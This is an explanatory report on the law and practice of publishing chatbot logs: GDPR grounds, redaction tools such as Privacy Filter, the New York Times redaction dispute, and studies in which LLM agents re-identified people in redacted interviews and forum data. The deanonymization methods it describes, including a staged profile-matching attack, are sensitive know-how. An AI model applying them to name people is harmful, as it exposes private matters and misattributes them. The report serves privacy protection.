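The EU's privacy regulators have considered a similar problem with Google's search logs, which the European Commission wants Google to share with competitors. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, wrote to the Commission that the anonymisation required in that case covers only the person who searched, and that the GDPR still applies in full to personal data about other individuals in the logs. She stressed that the board's comments were specific to that case, but the same point easily extends to chat logs. For example, removing a tenant's account number does not protect the landlord named in her letter.

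Third parties can't easily protect themselves. Anyone mentioned in a *sharetrawl* conversation may ask for its removal, but the request must include the share link, and a landlord whom a user mentions would have no reason to know that the conversation exists. Publishers should therefore be stricter about removing third parties' details than those of users, who had at least some say.

Children are another difficult case. Under the GDPR, people can consent for themselves to online services from age 16, though each country may lower that age to 13. A chatbot without accounts cannot reliably check a user's age. *sharetrawl* screens out child-safety material, but children's homework questions would pass the screen. A publisher could drop conversations in which the user seems young, but researchers would then lose evidence they need about how chatbots treat teenagers. Those conversations are better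 suited to a study that recruits families and keeps the text private.

Employees can consent to the publication of what they wrote, but not of their employer's secrets. If an engineer pastes in an unreleased design and asks for comments, the log may contain no personal data once her name is removed, so a privacy filter would let it through. Publishing it could still breach her contract and end the company's trade-secret protection, which depends on secrecy. In coding sessions, a licence to redistribute the code solves only part of the problem, because the prompts may contain information that was never in the repository. Publishers can reduce the risk by excluding business accounts, but people also use personal accounts for work.

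### Withdrawing after publication

Withdrawing consent works well before publication but badly afterwards. Researchers who have downloaded *sharetrawl* must delete their copies of a removed conversation when the maintainers notify them. The maintainers know whom to notify because they approved each request for access, but nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded an open release.

People ask to have a conversation removed by posting its share link on the dataset's public discussion page, so the request draws attention to it. A private form would avoid this.

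A publisher could wait a month or two between collecting a conversation and releasing it, so that anyone who changes their mind can withdraw completely. It could remind users shortly before this period ends. The publisher should also state in the consent form that deletion after release will be partial.

### Grounds for publication under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to anyone who offers a service to people in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Publishing personal data requires a legal ground, such as consent, a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned, or a task in the public interest that the law assigns to the publisher. Under the EDPB's draft research guidelines, scientific research can be a legitimate interest even when it is commercial, and it often carries significant weight.

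For raw chat logs, a legitimate interest is not enough by itself. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, religion, sexuality and a few other subjects. Anyone who uses such data needs an additional justification, such as:

- explicit consent
- a national or EU law that authorises the research
- the fact that the person "manifestly" made the data public

A large collection of chats will contain health data. Even if that data is a small share of the collection, the whole dataset counts as sensitive if its parts can't be processed separately, according to a ruling the EDPB cites from a case involving Meta.

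The third justification might cover a user who posts a conversation about his own illness on a public forum. It is much less likely to cover a conversation he shared with a friend through a link, and it can't cover details about his sister's illness, because she did not make them public.

The GDPR also makes some allowances for research. Researchers may normally reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, and keep it for longer. They may refuse a request for deletion if it would seriously damage the research, though losing one conversation in a million rarely would. To qualify, a project should meet the EDPB's six tests:

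- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to produce or apply knowledge in a new way

A project that fails one of the criteria for scientific research may still qualify if its leaders can justify it. One of the EDPB's examples of a qualifying project is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, has an ethics board review the project and publishes a paper. A retailer that analyses its customers for marketing would not qualify.

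Safety research on chat logs could therefore benefit from these allowances, but openly publishing the logs is harder to justify because it gives everyone access, including people who aren't doing research. In the EDPB's example of a research database, qualified researchers apply with a specific project, work on the data remotely, and can download only aggregated results. Under the guidelines, publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only with consent or in certain fields, such as research on politicians.

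### When de-identified text is no longer personal data

A publisher can avoid most of these requirements if the text is truly anonymous. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such coded data is not automatically personal data for every recipient (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte.

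The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the data was personal for the SRB when it collected the comments. By the same reasoning, coded logs that an AI company gives to a university may be anonymous for the university, but the company must still have told its users who would receive the logs.

The ruling helps gated releases much more than open ones. In another case, about a press release, the Court considered that the readers would include investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. The readers of an open dataset also include the nurse's colleagues, so the data is personal if any of them could reasonably identify her.

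The EDPB's draft on anonymisation turns this into three tests:

| Test | What the data must not allow | How the nurse's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Finding a combination of traits that belongs to only one person | Only one nurse in the collection lives in that town and has a son with asthma |
| No Linkage | Matching the record with other information about the same person | She asked about the same damp problem on a local forum under her own name |
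| No Inference | Working out something new and significant about a particular person | Her questions about leaving work early imply that she is ill |

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the publisher must examine whether anyone could use the weakness to single a person out. Long conversations will nearly always fail the first test, since hardly any two people write the same thing, so the outcome for open text usually depends on this further examination.

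Under the draft, a publisher also shouldn't rely on the argument that nobody has a motive to identify users, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A contractual ban on re-identification, such as the one in *sharetrawl*'s terms, can support technical protection but not replace it. A law against re-identification carries more weight than a contractual ban, unless there is evidence that people are likely to break the law.

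### Changes under discussion

The EU may change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that included a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. Member states rejected this part. They announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it keeps the current definition, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026). Final talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. The changes were still only planned on November 17, according to the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

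Even the narrower definition would probably have helped little with open releases, because some of their readers can identify the users. It could have made gated access easier.

The Commission's package would also add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, one that allows commercial aims. This change would matter more to safety researchers. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes a split in the Parliament. Some members want to confirm that training and testing AI systems can be research, and others want to exclude AI development. One of the two members leading the negotiations would limit the definition to independent work in the public interest. That might let a university study of chat logs keep the GDPR's research allowances but deny them to a similar study by an AI company.

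### Thinner rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on who holds the data. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) notes that de-identification serves a legal purpose more than a technical one, since removing the link to a person can take data outside the rules.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot about an illness. Where HIPAA applies, an organisation can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from the rest. In the nurse's case, it would have to remove her town but could keep her job and the mention of her son's asthma. The organisation can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

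California's consumer privacy law covers larger businesses but not non-profits such as Ai2. A business that treats data as de-identified must take reasonable steps to keep it that way, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. Binding recipients is easy in a gated release but hard when anyone can download the file without agreeing to anything. The law also excludes information that people have made available to the general public, so the dispute over share links matters here too.

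Federal regulators can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, so a company that told users their chats were private would take a serious legal risk by publishing them. But such a promise doesn't prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over logs, as a judge ordered OpenAI to do with ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case.

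## Removing identifying details and what the removal costs

Once a publisher has permission to release a collection, it has to remove details that could identify people. Publishers mostly use software for this, which misses some identifiers and also removes harmless text that researchers may need.

### The procedure

De-identification usually takes five steps:

1. Search the text with patterns for identifiers that have a fixed form, such as email addresses and card numbers.
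2. Run a trained detector to find names, postal addresses and other identifiers that can take many forms.
3. Delete what these searches found, or put something else in its place.
4. Remove metadata or make it less precise.
5. Have people read a random sample of the result, then fix whatever let the remaining identifiers through.

Patterns take little compute to run, and their behavior is predictable. An email pattern matches an @ sign with the right kind of text on each side, so it will miss an address spelled out as "karen dot holt at example dot com". A pattern also can't distinguish a private mobile number from a public helpline, but a trained detector often can because it uses the surrounding words.

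The replacement determines how much of the meaning survives. Take the sentence "Amy owes Tom £200, so Tom has blocked Amy":

| Method | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the names | "owes £200, so has blocked" | Hard to follow |
| Use one label | "[person] owes [person] £200, so [person] has blocked [person]" | Readable, but nobody can tell who did what |
| Number the labels | "[person 1] owes [person 2] £200, so [person 2] has blocked [person 1]" | Keeps the roles, but still looks unnatural to a model |
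| Invent new names | "Ruth owes Sam £200, so Sam has blocked Ruth" | Reads naturally, but may change the gender or background a name suggests |

Replacing real names with invented ones also helps when the detector misses a name, because readers can't easily tell the real name from the invented ones around it. If numbered labels are used instead, they should restart from 1 in each conversation. A number that always stood for the same person would link that person's appearances across the whole collection.

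A text filter doesn't remove metadata. The publisher can round times to the day or month, give the country without the state, and drop the request header. Hashing alone doesn't protect internet addresses of the older type (IPv4), because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can hash every one and look for matches. To prevent this, the publisher has to mix a secret value into each address before hashing it. Less precise metadata is also less useful for research. For example, rounding would have made the WildChat study of reply speed impossible, because it needed times to the second.

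Reading a sample by hand shows roughly how many conversations still contain identifiers. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations from the finished dataset and find no identifiers, the share that still contain one is probably below 0.3%. In a dataset of a million conversations, that could still be as many as 3,000. To halve this limit, reviewers would have to read twice as many conversations and still find no identifiers. They should also sample each major language separately, since an English-speaking team could otherwise approve a dataset that still has many phone numbers in its Turkish conversations.

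### How Privacy Filter labels text

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector that anyone can download. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a publisher doesn't have to send unredacted conversations to another company. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

In the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, OpenAI (2026) describes a language model that the company converted from writing text to labelling it. The filter looks for eight categories of identifier:

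- names of private people, including usernames
- addresses and other locations tied to a private person
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web addresses and internet addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to online services

The filter splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores each token against 33 possible labels. One label means ordinary text. Each of the other 32 combines one of the eight categories with the token's place in the identifier: the beginning, the middle, the end, or the whole of it. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" should score highest as the beginning of a name and "Morgan" as the end of one.

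A second stage picks the best sequence of labels for the text as a whole. It rules out impossible sequences, such as an "end of phone number" label directly after ordinary text. Users can adjust this stage to flag more or less text. Flagging more raises recall and lowers precision.

### Scores and weaknesses

On PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text in several languages, the filter reached 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall. OpenAI then reviewed text that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and judged much of it to be personal information. Excluding those cases raised precision to 96.8% and barely changed recall.

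These are good scores, but the filter did much worse on some of OpenAI's own tests. One test measured how far it depends on clues, such as the words "my home landline number" next to the number itself:

| Type of identifier | Recall with the clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
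| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

This is a serious weakness for chat logs, because people often paste in material without explaining it. A column of phone numbers from a spreadsheet may have no nearby text to indicate what the numbers are.

The filter also does worse in many other languages. When OpenAI put the clue before the identifier, recall was 95.6% in English but between 71.5% (Turkish) and 82.1% (Korean) in 11 other languages. The model card elsewhere gives 86.3% for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples, so the gap may be smaller, but all 11 languages scored below that figure too.

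Long conversations cause a different problem. In another test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The filter missed more of these numbers as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI thinks the training data had too few such cases, but the filter's design may also set a limit. In each of its eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel at most 1,024 tokens, which is less than a thousand words of English. More training would not extend that range.

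Publishers can improve the filter by training it further on text like their own. On synthetic legal questions and medical consultations, its precision was 41.4% and its recall 79.5%. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the available training examples, both were about 96%. The initial precision was low partly because this benchmark counts only the author's details as personal, so flagging other people's names counted as an error. Someone publishing chat logs would want those names removed, and would need to label them as personal in their own training examples.

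Except for one set of computer code, the test sets in the model card are all synthetic, so these rates may not hold for real conversations. OpenAI warns that the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity and recommends human review for sensitive material such as medical and legal text.

### One conversation through redaction

Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave many clues in the text. Suppose the nurse with the damp flat sends a chatbot this message:

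> Please tidy up this cover letter. I'm Karen Holt, of 14 Mill Lane, Eastmere, and I'd like to apply for the post of senior nurse at Eastmere Children's Clinic. I started its Saturday asthma group in 2019, after my own son's diagnosis. My manager, Priya Nair, will give me a reference when she is back from the hearing about the medication error. My number is 07700 900412.

With the names, address and phone number replaced, it reads:

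> Please tidy up this cover letter. I'm [person 1], of [address], and I'd like to apply for the post of senior nurse at Eastmere Children's Clinic. I started its Saturday asthma group in 2019, after my own son's diagnosis. My manager, [person 2], will give me a reference when she is back from the hearing about the medication error. My number is [phone].

The clinic's name is still there because Privacy Filter has no category for employers. Anyone who works at the clinic will know who started the asthma group, and so will learn that her son has asthma. The manager is in a worse position, because she never used the chatbot and her colleagues can now read that she attended a hearing about a medication error.

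A person or a language model could rewrite the message in broader terms. "Eastmere Children's Clinic" could become "a clinic", the asthma group "a patient group", and the manager could be "away". The assistant's reply would need the same changes, since a redrafted letter repeats most of the original. This would protect both women much better, but it would also remove evidence a safety researcher might want to study. A careful assistant should probably warn the nurse not to mention a confidential hearing in a job application. The rewritten version would leave out the hearing, so nobody could tell that the assistant had failed to warn her.

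### How many identifiers get through

If 50,000 conversations in a collection of a million contained one identifier each, and the software caught 97% of those identifiers, 1,500 conversations would be published with an identifier still in them.

Conversations that contain several identifiers are riskier, because a single miss is enough. If the software catches each identifier with probability r, and a conversation contains k of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − rᵏ. For the same 50,000 conversations, the number still containing an identifier would be:

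| Recall | 1 identifier each | 3 identifiers each | 10 identifiers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 13,550 | 32,566 |
| 97% | 1,500 | 4,366 | 13,129 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 150 | 498 |

These rates are made up, and the formula treats each miss as independent, but real misses tend to cluster. A detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. Clustering reduces the number of conversations affected but puts more of the risk on certain people. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so people whose names are rare in the training data get less protection.

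An identifier that one detector misses is often hard for another to catch. A second detector would therefore catch less than 97% of the 1,500 identifiers that the first one missed, leaving more than 45. A second detector that works differently, such as one trained on other languages, is more useful than a second version of the same one.

### What remained in WildChat

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of personal details left after cleaning. It examined the first version of WildChat, which Ai2 had already cleaned with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool. The researchers ran a commercial Microsoft detector on 5,000 of the English conversations, one from each hashed address, and it flagged personal information in over 70% of the users' queries.

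The 70% figure counts queries in which the detector flagged something, not queries that exposed a real person. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and many of the people were probably fictional. The detector found a person's name in 89% of requests for stories, but also in 63% of requests for personal advice and 48% of translation requests. It also made mistakes, such as labelling pieces of code as web addresses.

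The detector flagged few leftover email, postal or internet addresses, but when the team checked them by hand, almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. One item labelled as a passport number was a real passport number. Most items labelled as international bank account numbers were actually access keys for services such as Telegram, which a stranger could perhaps have used.

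Organisation names were among the most common items, and Privacy Filter's standard categories would leave most of them in. A publisher who wants to remove employers' names, as in the nurse's case, would have to train the filter to do so.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the conversations by sensitive topic. One conversation could have several:

| Topic | Share of conversations |
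|---|---|
| Academic work and education | 29.9% |
| Quoted code | 19.5% |
| Fandom | 14.0% |
| Hobbies and habits | 8.7% |
| Financial and corporate information | 7.2% |
| Sexual and erotic content | 6.3% |
| Applications for jobs, visas and so on | 4.2% |
| Healthcare | 4.1% |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% |
| Politics and religion | 0.7% |

The team checked 20 positive labels for each topic and found 87% of them correct on average. They did not measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed. The categories are also very broad, and most people would mind having a homework question published less than a question about steroids.

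Many sensitive conversations contain nothing that a detector is built to find. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, in a message with no identifier. The message is fairly harmless by itself, but the hashed address could link it to a signed letter that the same person pasted in on another day.

The researchers notified WildChat's maintainers before publishing. The figures are for the dataset as it was in 2024, and later versions may contain fewer of these details.

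### The logs in the New York Times case

Too much redaction can also make a dataset useless, as happened in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers have brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT logs for copies of their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Wang thought the sample's limited size, the de-identification and a protective order on the parties' use of the data adequately protected users' privacy.

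In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) had objected that de-identification removes too little, because a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after the names and numbers are gone. It offered to search the sample for conversations connected with the publishers' work, and to describe the rest with automatic labels instead of text. The publishers themselves estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations were relevant, or 0.001% to 0.006%.

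The sample OpenAI delivered in December drew complaints that the company had removed too much. OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that at a hearing on January 15, 2026, Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and redact less. She also called the data "unusable", as did OpenAI's opponents, according to the transcript quoted in the publishers' later request for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The request does not identify the tool as Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released three months after the hearing.

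OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week later. The publishers say that many redactions remained, including some that hid their own names and web addresses, and that this hampered their searches. A newspaper's name is harmless public information to most readers, but it is one of the most useful things in the log for someone checking whether ChatGPT copied that newspaper.

OpenAI's objection and the publishers' complaint could both be right. Software can black out every web address in a conversation but leave in a full account of someone's debts, because it detects certain kinds of words rather than everything that is private. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how well a dataset protects people.

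In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. The two sides were to agree on how to de-identify them in light of her earlier rulings, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she postponed ruling on an earlier request for sanctions.

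In July, the publishers made their longer request, asking the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, partly because of the redactions and partly because they accuse OpenAI of deleting logs it should have kept. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company defended its work as one of the largest and most complex productions of evidence in American litigation. The excessive redaction in the first version is well documented, but the claim that OpenAI was deliberately obstructing the case has not been proven.

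OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company's own running account, covers events up to the end of October and includes no ruling on the July request. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main dispute, whether copyright law allows this kind of training, was also undecided on November 2.

### Research that redaction damages

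Redaction does little harm to some safety research. A researcher can still count refusals, see whether a model flatters its users, or sort conversations by topic after all the names are removed. Redaction does the most harm when the identifier is part of what the researcher wants to study.

Removing identifying details most clearly hinders research on privacy failures. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many attempts in WildChat to make the model reveal phone numbers or home addresses. If a filter replaces the address in the model's answer, researchers can see that the model gave one, but not whether it was a real person's address, which would be a dangerous leak, or a made-up one, which would be an ordinary factual error.

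Redaction makes factual errors harder to check. To find out whether a model invented a source, a researcher needs the author's name and often the web address. If a chatbot gave a suicidal user a helpline number and the number is redacted, the researcher can't tell whether the line had closed years earlier. Privacy Filter should leave public numbers alone, but OpenAI acknowledges that the tool sometimes removes public information when the context is unclear.

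Removing identifying details can also remove evidence needed to study fraud and discrimination. A phishing email may depend on a web address that differs from a bank's real one by a single letter. A study of whether a model gives worse career advice to people with foreign-sounding names needs the names, or at least substitutes that suggest the same background.

Redaction can also break the logs of coding agents. On a benchmark of real code, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the text in passwords and keys, but about a quarter of what it flagged was neither. Replacing a harmless identifier in a file may stop the program from running, and then researchers can't repeat the session with a newer model. When researchers replay ordinary chats, odd labels or unnatural names may make a model treat the conversation as a test, as may have happened in *DelusionEval*.

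Publishers can measure how much redaction damages a dataset before releasing it. They can run the same LLM judge on the original and redacted versions of a sample and publish how often its answers differ. If the judge finds invented sources in 4% of the original replies but only 1% of the redacted ones, researchers will know not to use the dataset to study how common invented sources are.

Publishers can also label the conversations before redacting them. A judge could read the original text and record that a reply contained a private person's real address, or that a helpline number was out of date. The publisher could then release that label with the redacted conversation, but researchers would have to take the label on trust.

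## Testing whether people can still be identified

The best way to test whether a reader could still identify who wrote a redacted text is to try it. Since December 2025, several research teams have done this with text that publishers had already redacted, and have named some of the people in it. Most of the teams used AI agents that can search the web.

### How ordinary facts lead to a name

The nurse's redacted cover letter still mentioned the Saturday asthma group she had started. Her colleagues would recognise her from that, but a stranger would need an outside source, such as an old clinic newsletter, to find her name.

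A few facts can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites early research by Latanya Sweeney, who found that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States.

Two data releases in 2006 made it widely known that people can sometimes be identified from records without names. The internet company AOL published search histories without its users' names, but some people had searched for themselves or pasted in their CVs. Netflix published film ratings, also without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that a few ratings could link a nameless record to a public profile on the film site IMDb.

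At the time, this took expert knowledge and specially written software. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both cases with AI agents that had only general instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent received a few of one person's ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that person's record among 1,000. With eight ratings, GPT-5 was right 99% of the time. With two, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for the original method.

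The team removed AOL search histories in which people had identified themselves. From the rest, they picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web search named 10 people whose identities the team could confirm from public records. Because the team chose histories that seemed likely to be identifiable, one in four is not the rate for AOL users in general. Still, a general-purpose tool can now attach names to those 10 people's searches, which had been public for about twenty years.

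### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI. An AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer asked the questions, and the company redacted some details before publication.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether the scientists could be identified from their interviews. A model first picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. Li repeated the searches until they produced no new matches with "very high" confidence, then checked the results by hand. She linked six of the 24 interviews to specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only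 narrows the search to those people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Six is a quarter of the selected interviews but only about 5% of the scientists. The format also made identification easier, because the interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result and drew out more detail with follow-up questions. Chatbots ask follow-up questions too, but seldom about something the user has published.

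Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by January 8, 2026. A spokesperson said that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity, according to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*.

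The reply reasonably answers whether participants agreed to publication, but it is weaker on whether they understood the risk. Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept to that, since it attributed nothing to anyone, but a participant could easily have taken it as a promise of anonymity. The reply also limits what Li's result proves, because if the redaction was only a courtesy, the six matches don't show how well thorough de-identification would have worked.

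Other teams have tested the same interviews:

| Test | Interviews tried | Matches | How the team checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 of the 125 scientists | 6 publications | By hand |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists only | 6 people | By hand, against public records |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of the 125 scientists | 9 people, plus 2 judged wrong | By hand |

Lermen and colleagues identified nine of the 125 scientists, or about 7%. Their agent refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases.

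Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of those pointed only to Anthropic's dataset. They repeated the searches and counted a match if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 people, or 3.4%. The rate was higher among scientists than among other workers.

None of these teams had a list of the participants' real names, so all four counts depend on judgement. Repeating a search removes lucky guesses, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

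### Interviews with known answers

To avoid this problem, Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A model wrote an invented interview for each person using facts from those pages, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The team then tried 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using only what they had learned in training.

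These rates are far above the 3.4% for the real interviews, probably because all 822 people had a public page. The test therefore measures how well models identify people who are easy to look up. Occupation made a large difference even within this group. If only confident answers count, models identified about half of the professors but 6% of the actors. A professor's position, field and publications are all online and together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

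The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. An attacker could keep only the high-confidence names and have a mostly correct list.

Masking names helped only a little. Wen and Li used Presidio, the tool that had cleaned the first version of WildChat, to mask names in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person interviewed. After masking, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true facts with false ones of the same kind worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Some models noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person. False facts would also make a log useless for checking whether a chatbot's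 advice suited the user.

### Matching accounts at scale

A web search for each person is slow. Lermen and colleagues also designed a faster attack that compares two large sets of profiles, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model summarises each person's posts as a list of facts, such as job, city and interests.
2. **Search.** Software converts the summaries into numbers and finds the most similar profiles in the other set.
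3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen level.

In the main test, the attacker has a person's LinkedIn profile and tries to find their account on Hacker News, a technology forum. An employer searching a chat collection for one employee would face a similar problem. The people in the test had linked the two accounts themselves, and the team removed the links and other direct identifiers. In two further tests, the team split each Reddit user's history in two and tried to match the halves.

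| Test | Accounts to search | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, two sets of film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | – | About a third |

An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts at either 90% or 99% precision. The new attack's recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Recall at 99% precision is less certain, because the same series of runs gives 33.0% for 89,000 accounts instead of 45.1%.

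The film test is the most useful of the three for a publisher, because it shows how much the risk of identification depends on the amount of text. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of forums and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A person with fifty conversations in a collection is therefore probably much easier to identify than a person with one.

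### Correct and false identifications

Suppose an attack has 45% recall and 99% precision, and 1,000 people in a collection have a matching profile somewhere online. The attack names 450 of them correctly and gives about five wrong names, since 99% of its answers are right. A less cautious attacker who accepts 90% precision gets 54% recall, which means 540 correct names and 60 wrong ones.

But these figures assume that everyone has a profile to find. In a real collection many people don't, and the attack may name somebody for them anyway. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

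Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, and TPR is the share of those people whom the attack names correctly, which is its recall. FMR is the share of them whom it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it gives any name at all. With invented but plausible rates of 45% for TPR and 0.5% for the other two, the results are:

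| People with a match | People without one | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 450 | 500 | 47% |

The attack is equally dangerous to the 450 people in every row. In the last row, it also attaches 500 names to other people's conversations about debts or illnesses. A person falsely named may have trouble proving that the conversation isn't theirs, and may never have used the chatbot.

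An attacker can demand more confidence in each match and accept fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find 9% of those people, at 90% precision. This estimate is uncertain because they tested the attack on only about 5,000 people without a match. The formula gives 90% precision only if the attack named nobody for any of them, and zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, a search through 10,000 people, one of whom has a match, would produce about six wrong names and usually no right one.

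### Evidence from chat logs

The success rates from tests on interviews and forum profiles don't apply directly to a collection of chat logs such as WildChat. The interviewed scientists described a published project at length, and the forum users had written many comments under one account, while most people in WildChat appear once or twice with a short request. But people also paste letters into a chatbot and tell it things they would never post on a forum. The average chat user is probably harder to identify than the people in these tests, while a minority with long histories or pasted documents may be easier.

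Researchers have run only a few tests on real chat logs. In the earliest, *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) noticed that some WildChat users were asking for news articles. They searched the websites of two news agencies for text similar to the chatbot's replies and tied 78 conversations to the agencies through 111 published articles. Most of the articles had appeared within a day of the conversation. One journalist had pasted in a whole WhatsApp exchange that included a source's phone number and health details about the source's children. WildChat's maintainers removed the conversations after the researchers told them, but the dataset was already public.

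Anyone who publishes what a chatbot wrote for them creates this kind of link, whether the text is a news article, a product description or a piece of code. Removing names from the log does not prevent the link, because the rest of the text still matches the published version.

Ko and colleagues tried to identify the users of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. From 1,916 sessions they selected 30 that touched on private matters, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent together. The agent correctly named one person, whose location, employer, research topic and timing of career events were enough in combination to identify them. The team could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. One success in such a small group shows that identification is possible but gives no useful estimate of how often it would happen.

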